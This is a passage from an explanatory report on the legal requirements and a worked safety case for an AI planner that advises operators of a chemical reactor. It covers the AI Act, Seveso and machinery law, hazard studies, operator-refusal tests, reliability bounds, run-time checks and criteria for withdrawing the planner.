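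Even there, the planner has to be a safety component. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines this as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, describe safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for it to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A planner that only saves steam probably falls outside the narrower description, but its failure might still endanger people. A company that relies on the narrower reading should record why a bad plan could not cause harm.

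An AI system can also be high-risk through product law. This applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. For a distillation column, the most relevant category is pressure equipment. Software that shuts off the steam to keep a vessel below its permitted pressure could qualify, but software that chooses an economical reflux rate normally would not. The 2024 text also listed machinery law. Suppliers should check the amended version, because the 2026 changes could affect how machinery law and the AI Act apply together.

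According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The duties include risk management, data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to override it, and its supplier must help them stay aware of automation bias. Giving them only an "accept" button would therefore not be enough to comply.

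The Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. Machinery generally means an assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part. Pumps, compressors and grinding mills fit this definition, but a distillation column does not. The regulation requires an outside assessment of safety components that have fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to perform safety functions. This wording may not cover a network that stops learning before installation.

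A planner that only chooses a mill's speed is not such a safety component. But a company that adds a planner to an existing mill may become legally responsible as the mill's manufacturer if the change was not foreseen by the original manufacturer, creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and requires new protective measures. Under the regulation, this is a "substantial modification", a term that also covers digital changes.

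### Major-hazard law and the review of changes

For many chemical plants, the law on major accidents matters more than the AI Act. The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) applies to sites that hold dangerous substances above set quantities. For liquefied flammable gases, the lower tier starts at 50 tonnes and the upper tier at 200. Great Britain's similar Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) require operators to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences. Under both, operators of upper-tier sites must also produce a safety report.

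These duties apply whether or not the software uses AI. If a planner changes how the site controls a major hazard, the safety report must still be accurate. Suppose the report says that a column runs at least 10 per cent below its pressure limit. A planner that saves energy by running the column 3 per cent below the limit would make the report wrong, even if every interlock still worked.

Management of change is the practice of reviewing a modification before making it. Seveso sites need procedures for planning modifications. If a change could significantly affect major-accident hazards, the operator must also review its safety documents and inform the authority before making it. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management rule requires covered plants to have written procedures for changes to technology, equipment and operating procedures,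 except for like-for-like replacements. The review must cover the technical basis of the change, its effect on safety and any new operating procedures. Affected workers need training before the change takes effect.

Installing a planner or moving it from advice to direct control would normally be such a change. The Liaison Council also requires change management when introducing AI alters facilities, systems or procedures, but leaves the method to other rules.

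| Document | Kind and status in October 2026 | Bearing on a planner outside the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso III Directive; COMAH 2015 | Binding law; EU states apply the directive through national law | Prevent major accidents, keep safety documents accurate, review significant changes |
| Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 | Binding law in Great Britain | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable |
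| US process safety management rule | Binding law for covered plants | Review and document changes, train workers |
| EU AI Act | Binding law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | High-risk duties only if the planner meets the Act's tests |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding law; applies from 20 January 2027 | Applies to machinery, including substantial modifications |
| IEC 61511, second edition | Standard; voluntary unless law or contract requires it | Limits on what ordinary control may count for |
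| IEC 61508, second edition | Standard; voluntary unless law or contract requires it | Requirements for the separate safety system |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published technical report without requirements | Methods for protecting AI-controlled equipment |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 in draft in April 2026 | No published requirements to claim yet |
| Japanese guidelines, second edition | Official advice | Levels of quality for the learned part |
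| CISA and partners' principles | Official advice | Security, governance and oversight |

Regulators and courts often use IEC 61511 as evidence of good practice, even where the law does not require companies to follow it. A company that departs from it should therefore be able to show that its own method is at least as safe.

### What the rules leave open

None of these documents sets a maximum forecast error for a planner outside the safety function, or specifies which error to measure. The Japanese guidelines come closest, but they leave numerical targets to an agreement between the plant and its supplier. The two could agree on a small average error on held-out records, but a model could meet that target and still predict that the process will respond in the wrong direction to the actions the planner chooses.

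Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume a dangerous failure rate below $10^{-5}$ per hour, but this limit does not show that a planner achieves that rate, which is about 0.088 failures a year. A planner that decides once a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year, so it would have to fail dangerously in only about one in six million decisions. Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from many similar valves, but a planner's errors depend on the plant and its feed, and they can recur whenever the same conditions return.

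The rules also don't settle how much credit a hazard study should give the operator for catching bad proposals. A study may assume that an operator who checks each proposal catches nine out of ten bad ones, but the usual figures for human reliability come from other tasks. None of the rules specifies how to test that assumption by giving operators proposals that are plausible but wrong.

Retraining is the hardest case for management of change. Treating every weekly update as a change means 52 reviews a year, which reviewers may soon approve without much thought, but exempting all updates could leave the plant with a model that nobody has reviewed by the end of the year. A company could approve some types of update in advance and send all others for full review. For example, it could pre-approve updates that alter no predicted response by more than 10 per cent and pass a fixed set of tests.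 The company would have to provide its own justification for the 10 per cent limit.

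## A safety case for an advisory planner, worked through

Suppose a company owns a real version of Ricker's reactor, the simulated vessel that shuts down at 3000 kPa, and wants a planner to advise its operators. Three ordinary controllers hold the production rate, the pressure and the share of A in the purge at their setpoints. Every 30 minutes the planner forecasts the next ten hours and proposes three new setpoints, which an operator enters by hand or refuses. Apart from the reactor and its shutdown limit, the plant details and numbers are hypothetical.

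| Pressure (kPa) | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2850 | Highest pressure setpoint the planner may propose |
| 2880 | Highest pressure its forecast may reach |
| 2940 | An alarm sounds |
| 2960 | An override vents gas to the flare |
| 3000 | The safety instrumented system (SIS) stops both feeds |
| 3200 | The relief valve opens |

The override is a small controller with its own pressure sensor and valve. It belongs to ordinary control, not to the SIS.

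### The claim and its limits

The company claims that while version 1 of the planner advises operators within its permitted range, high pressure will rupture the vessel no more than once in 50,000 years (0.00002 times a year). The range covers steady running and production changes between 100 and 130 kmol/h, provided that the plant tests included the feed composition and all ten measurements are working. It excludes start-ups, shutdowns and maintenance. The operator compares each proposal with a second pressure reading, may refuse it without asking permission, and can turn the planner off.

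*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the claims, arguments and evidence in such cases into types. The company's claim is "envelope-constrained", meaning that it holds only inside a tested operating range and that something must detect when the system leaves that range. The company also makes an "actuation-limited" claim, that the planner cannot send commands to equipment. Engineers can test this directly by trying to write a setpoint from the planner's computer.

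Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that claims that a system was no worse than an existing one often lacked a defined threshold. Their example shows that a threshold can also be too loose. When an AI model replaced one of two people scoring government tenders, the two scores were inconsistent in 2.8 per cent of cases, compared with 3.0 per cent for two people. The acceptance threshold was 5 per cent, so a process that produced inconsistent scores two-thirds more often than two people did could still have met it. The company should therefore fix its figure of 0.00002 before anyone sees the results.

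To support the claim, the company has to show that:

- engineers have identified how the planner could contribute to high pressure
- the model is accurate enough within the range
- the proposals respect the limits
- operators are able to refuse bad proposals
- the protective equipment works whatever the planner does
- nobody changes the planner or the plant without a review.

### Adapting a method made for perception

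Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work on a learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a system that brakes for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in the full process.

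AMLAS is mainly for models that engineers train once on labelled examples, especially classifiers. The planner's dynamics model also learns from recorded examples, but the planner as a whole works differently from a classifier. In one AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is wrong in up to a fifth of images, and the car compensates with a majority vote over successive frames. Voting would not help a planner whose model underestimates how much extra feed raises the pressure, because the same error would recur at every recalculation. The planner's proposals also change the measurements it receives next, and its optimiser searches for plans that the model scores too highly.

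*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to learned controllers. It assesses whole sequences of actions instead of single outputs, and replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification. In its example, a simulated vehicle must reach a goal in at least 60 per cent of trials, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of trials.

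| Test | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random starts | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| 250 starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle seemed to pass until the verification team started it in difficult positions. Even the results from random starts are weak evidence about unsafe zones, because an average of 15.5 steps could include many trials with more than 20. For the reactor, a separate team should choose difficult starting states, such as 2840 kPa with unusually high B in the feed, and keep them from the developers. The team should report the highest pressure in each run as well as the average.

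### Finding the hazards

The main evidence is a hazard study by process engineers, operators and someone who understands the optimiser. They ask what would happen if a proposal were too large, too late, in the wrong order or based on an old reading. For example, the purge removes some useful A and C, so an objective that rewards production may favour a smaller purge. B would then build up and leave less room for the reacting gases. If the build-up takes longer than ten hours, the forecast can end before the pressure rises. The planner therefore needs a limit on how much B remains in the reactor at the end of each plan.

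The study should also cover safe proposals. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists dangerous and safe instructions that a passenger might give a self-driving car in nine driving situations, and argues separately that the car rejects the dangerous ones and accepts the safe ones. On the reactor, a person judges the software's proposals rather than the reverse, but whether a proposal is safe also depends on the situation. Raising both feeds by 5 per cent may be routine at 2750 kPa and harmful at 2850 kPa with the purge valve already wide open.

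No study finds every hazard. Independent reviewers and simulated faults can reveal more, but it is better to have protection that works whether or not the study identified the hazard. The SIS stops the feeds at 3000 kPa whatever caused the pressure to rise. A missed hazard can still make the SIS act more often, so engineers should investigate every unexplained rise above 2940 kPa.

### A model that is accurate enough

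Engineers following AMLAS check whether data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For this reactor, relevant data date from after the last major modification, and complete data include test moves in both directions across the range of feeds. Accurate data have correct timestamps on the purge analyser, and balanced data include enough production changes among the long periods of steady running. Engineers also add the response checks and forecasts on held-out data described earlier.

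The model could do well on all of these tests without being tested on the plans that the optimiser prefers. The company therefore carries out the planner's own proposals during 19 production changes, with an engineer present and the override active. Suppose the largest error in the pressure forecast is 40 kPa. By the conformal method described earlier, 40 kPa is then a 95 per cent bound on the error for similar changes. With 50 production changes a year, the company should still expect two or three larger errors annually. A 99 per cent bound would require 99 changes, which would take about two years. The trials also have to use the final planner, because a different margin or objective would lead the optimiser to different plans.

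The forecast limit is set at 2880 kPa because adding the 40 kPa and another 20 kPa for sensor error gives 2940 kPa, the pressure at which the alarm sounds. If the pressure then rises by 5 kPa a minute, the operator has 12 minutes before the SIS acts. That leaves little time to spare, since participants without advice in the formaldehyde experiment took 6 to 13 minutes on average to make the corrective adjustment.

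### Proposals that stay within limits

A separate program, a simple kind of safety filter, checks each proposal with a mass balance and deliberately wide error bounds. Engineers test it with thousands of bad proposals, including some just over each limit. The program must also check what happens if the operator enters only part of a proposal, such as raising production without making the proposed change to the purge. With three setpoints there are only six ways to do this, so it can check them all.

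Like any safety filter, this program would fail if given a faulty reading, so it should compare two pressure sensors and block all proposals if their readings differ by more than 20 kPa. The sensors need separate connections to the vessel, since a plug in a shared pipe could make both wrong in the same way.

### An operator who can refuse

The company needs evidence that working operators will refuse harmful proposals. It can test this in a simulator by mixing plausible but harmful proposals with good ones under normal time pressure. If the operators refuse all 29 harmful proposals in a test, the company can be 95 per cent confident that they would refuse at least 90 per cent of similar ones. It must also count the good proposals they refuse, because an operator who refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones.

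Operators who expect harmful proposals in a simulator may be more careful than they would be in the control room after eleven months of good advice. Unannounced tests in the control room would be more realistic. The screen could show a harmful proposal and reveal that it was a test as soon as the operator clicked "accept", before anyone entered a setpoint. Too many tests would make operators doubt good advice, so the company might run one per operator per month.

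### Protection and the demand rate

The planner is outside the SIS, but it can still affect how often the vessel ruptures. Suppose that the SIS and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands, that they fail independently, and that the vessel ruptures if both fail. If $D$ is the number of demands a year, the rupture rate is

$$F = D \times 0.01 \times 0.01$$

If a planner raised the demand rate from one in ten years to one a year, the rupture rate would rise tenfold, from 0.00001 to 0.0001 a year. HSE's *Control systems* guidance tells designers to consider how failures of ordinary control could raise the demand rate, and to keep that control separate from the safety system.

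Hazard studies often calculate such rates by layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of a starting event by the chance that each protective layer fails. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, compares analysing one starting event with analysing several that lead to the same accident. The difference matters here because the planner adds to existing causes, such as a stuck purge valve. Suppose those causes already produce one demand in ten years, which uses half of the company's limit of 0.00002. The planner may then add at most one more demand in ten years.

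| Cause of high pressure | Events a year | Chance the override fails | Demands on the SIS a year | Ruptures a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing causes | 0.1 | No credit taken | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Planner, no override | 1 | – | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Planner, with override | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

With the override, the company can still meet its limit if one proposal a year is harmful enough to push the pressure past 2960 kPa. The planner makes 17,520 proposals a year, so at most one in 17,520 can be that harmful.

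All of this depends on the layers failing independently. If one in ten SIS failures had a cause that also disabled the relief valve, such as solids blocking both connections to the vessel, both would fail in about 11 of every 10,000 demands instead of 1. The rupture rate would then be about ten times the company's limit. To rule this out, the company needs a study of shared causes, regular tests of both devices, and maintenance arrangements that prevent one crew from making the same mistake on both.

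### Why the operator's approval earns no credit

Counting the operator as another independent layer is hard to justify. HSE (2016) describes demonstrating such independence as "problematic", because operators perform both control and risk-reduction tasks and may rely on the control system's own sensor. If the safety case did count the operator, it could tolerate more harmful proposals from the planner. For example, if operators refused nine out of ten, the planner could make ten a year and only one would reach the reactor.

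The safety case should take no credit for the operator's approval if the operator judges the proposal from the same readings or forecast as the planner, has too little time to check it, or has never shown that they can reject harmful proposals. It should also take none if the hazard study already counts the same person's response to the alarm. An operator who wrongly believes that the pressure is 2840 kPa may accept a harmful proposal and then dismiss the alarm as false. Counting the approval and the alarm response as independent would credit the operator with reducing risk by a factor of 100, even though a single mistake can defeat both.

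For this reactor, the company assumes that operators accept every harmful proposal. Operators' checks may prevent some accidents, but the company does not count them in its calculation. If it did, the operator would be part of the safety system under HSE's guidance, and the company would have to manage staffing, training and testing accordingly.

### Keeping the case valid after a change

Lee and colleagues propose a standard argument that a system "remains acceptably safe" after an update. The argument relies on a controlled release procedure, a comparison with the previous version, measurements within bounds set beforehand, and a record of who approved the change. For the planner, the comparison should include the response checks and the difficult starting states.

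*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) suggests labelling each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain after a change. If a crew installs a larger purge valve, the claim about the model becomes invalid because the model learned how the old valve behaves. The claim about hazards is uncertain until someone reviews it, while the results of the operators' tests may still be valid. This avoids repeating all the work after every change, provided the labels are right.

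A technician might recalibrate the purge analyser, or a supplier might alter the feed, without the planner's engineers hearing about it. To catch changes to equipment, the company can link the planner to the maintenance system, so that a work order on any relevant instrument or valve suspends proposals until an engineer restores them. Changes in the feed require run-time monitoring.

### What failure-free hours can prove

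A long record without harm looks like the most direct evidence, but it supports much weaker claims than people tend to expect. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

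| Time without a failure | Upper bound on failures a year |
|---|---|
| 840 hours | 31 |
| 1 year | 3 |
| 4 years | 0.75 |
| 34 years | 0.088 (0.00001 an hour) |

The first row matches the 35-day trial at ENEOS Materials. Its policy very probably did not fail dangerously 31 times a year, but 840 hours of operation alone are not enough to rule that out. On the reactor, showing that the planner makes no more than one harmful proposal a year takes three years of operation without a harmful proposal. Without the override, the limit would be one every ten years, which would take 30 years to show. Adding an independent layer therefore makes the plant safer and the claim much easier to test.

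The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, although fouling or a new feed could raise it. It also assumes that the model stays the same. If engineers replace the model every month and treat each version as new, no version runs long enough to bring the bound below about 36 failures a year.

The conditions also have to be representative. Four years of mostly steady running might include only eight switches to a rarely used feed. Success in all eight would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 31 per cent per switch.

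Finally, engineers have to review the proposals that operators refused, and the accepted ones that did no harm only because the operator later corrected them. Otherwise they could miss the planner's failures, because when an operator refuses a harmful proposal, the pressure never rises and the plant's records show nothing wrong.

Other evidence can strengthen a short operating record. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) derive the most pessimistic forecast consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs and the operating record. Suppose earlier tests make an assessor 90 per cent confident that the planner fails dangerously in no more than one production change in 5,000, and the assessor states no belief about how high the rate could be otherwise. Before any operation, the worst-case chance of a dangerous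 failure in the next 50 changes is 10.9 per cent. After 200 changes without such a failure, it falls to 1.9 per cent. With only 50 per cent initial confidence, it would be about 7 per cent after the same 200 changes.

The result depends heavily on the initial confidence, which has to come from tests. The method also treats production changes as independent, although several consecutive changes may use the same unusual feed. Salako and Muhammad cite related work in which even small departures from independence had a significant effect.

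### Checks while the planner runs

Lee and colleagues found that at most 10 per cent of the studies they reviewed linked claims to monitoring during operation. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose such links, so that a claim is reopened when an assumption it depends on fails. They have implemented only the design stage of their method, and their nuclear inspection robot is an illustrative example. The reactor needs only a short list of checks.

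| Condition | Response | Claim to review |
|---|---|---|
| The two pressure sensors differ by more than 20 kPa | Block all proposals | Proposals within limits |
| Feed or production is outside the tested range | Block all proposals | Model accuracy |
| The pressure forecast is wrong by more than 40 kPa | Suspend until an engineer reviews the model | Model accuracy |
| A proposal is more than ten minutes old | Remove it from the screen | None, unless this happens often |
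| The pressure alarm sounds | Remove the proposal and show the emergency procedure | Hazards |
| The model file differs from the approved version | Refuse to start | Control of changes |

When the planner stops, the ordinary controllers keep holding the last setpoints, which is safe only if the reactor can stay at them. The inspection robot can stop and wait for someone to collect it, but a reactor halfway through a production change keeps receiving feed. Each proposal should therefore leave the reactor in a condition that the ordinary controllers can hold without another proposal. Engineers can test this by switching the planner off at every stage of a simulated production change. The robot ignores its operator's commands in an emergency, whereas the reactor's operators must keep full control.

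The planner's computer should receive plant data through a one-way connection so that an attacker cannot use it to move a valve. An attacker could still change a number on the screen, and the operator might then enter it. The checking program should therefore run on a separate computer with separate accounts and send its own copy of the approved values to the operator's display. Engineers should also restrict who can alter the training data and digitally sign each approved model file so that the software can detect tampering.

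The log should contain the readings, model version, forecast, proposal, check results, the operator's response and the setpoints the operator entered. AMLAS calls for a record of erroneous outputs, and Imrie and colleagues extend it to sequences of states. For this reactor, a useful record would cover the ten hours before and after any rise above 2940 kPa, because the decision that caused the rise may have come long before the alarm.

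### When to withdraw the planner

The company should write down the conditions for withdrawal before the planner starts, when nobody yet depends on the savings. It suspends the planner after any harmful proposal, whether or not an operator accepted it, and after any action by the override or SIS that the planner may have contributed to. Investigators then have to find the cause and show that the correction works.

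One harmful proposal in three years would raise the 95 per cent upper bound from 1 to about 1.6 a year. The record would then no longer support the claim, though it would not prove that the true rate exceeds one a year. The company could add protection, narrow the permitted range or collect more evidence. If a second harmful proposal had the same cause, the company should withdraw the planner, because the first investigation would have failed.

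The company should also suspend the planner if, over time, the pressure alarm sounds clearly more often than it did before the planner was introduced, or if operators begin to accept harmful proposals in the monthly tests. Good energy savings should not delay suspension in either case.

### What direct control would require

Good results from the planner's advice would not by themselves justify giving it direct control. Operators may have refused the worst proposals, delayed others until conditions improved, or entered only the parts they trusted, so engineers have to judge the planner by everything it proposed. A reasonable minimum would be three years with one model version and no harmful proposals, including 99 production changes with forecast errors inside the margin. The company would also need a new safety case and a formal review of the move to direct control.

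If the planner were in direct control, IEC 61511's limits on ordinary control would apply to it. The minimum of 0.088 dangerous failures a year would not weaken the existing calculation, which already allows for one a year. However, the override would have to be independent of any hardware the planner uses. The checking program would have to block bad setpoints automatically, and the distributed control system (DCS) would need its own fixed limits on each setpoint and on how quickly it can change.

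The DCS would also have to detect when the planner has frozen and return to setpoints that engineers have already tested. Operators would need a single control that disconnects the planner, and regular practice at changing production without it. The company would have to replace the one-way connection with one that can write to the DCS, so it should restrict the new connection to the three setpoints and repeat the security tests.

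The company could start with the production setpoint alone, in a narrower range and with an engineer present. If the planner later updated its setpoints every six minutes, it would make 87,600 decisions a year, five times as many as in advisory mode. The earlier record would cover only some of the situations it would then face.

Direct control may not be worth this work. A production change on this reactor takes about ten hours, so an operator who takes two minutes to check a proposal costs the company very little. The case for direct control would be stronger if the log contained many good proposals that operators missed because they were busy. Even then, the company could first try making the proposals less frequent or easier to enter.
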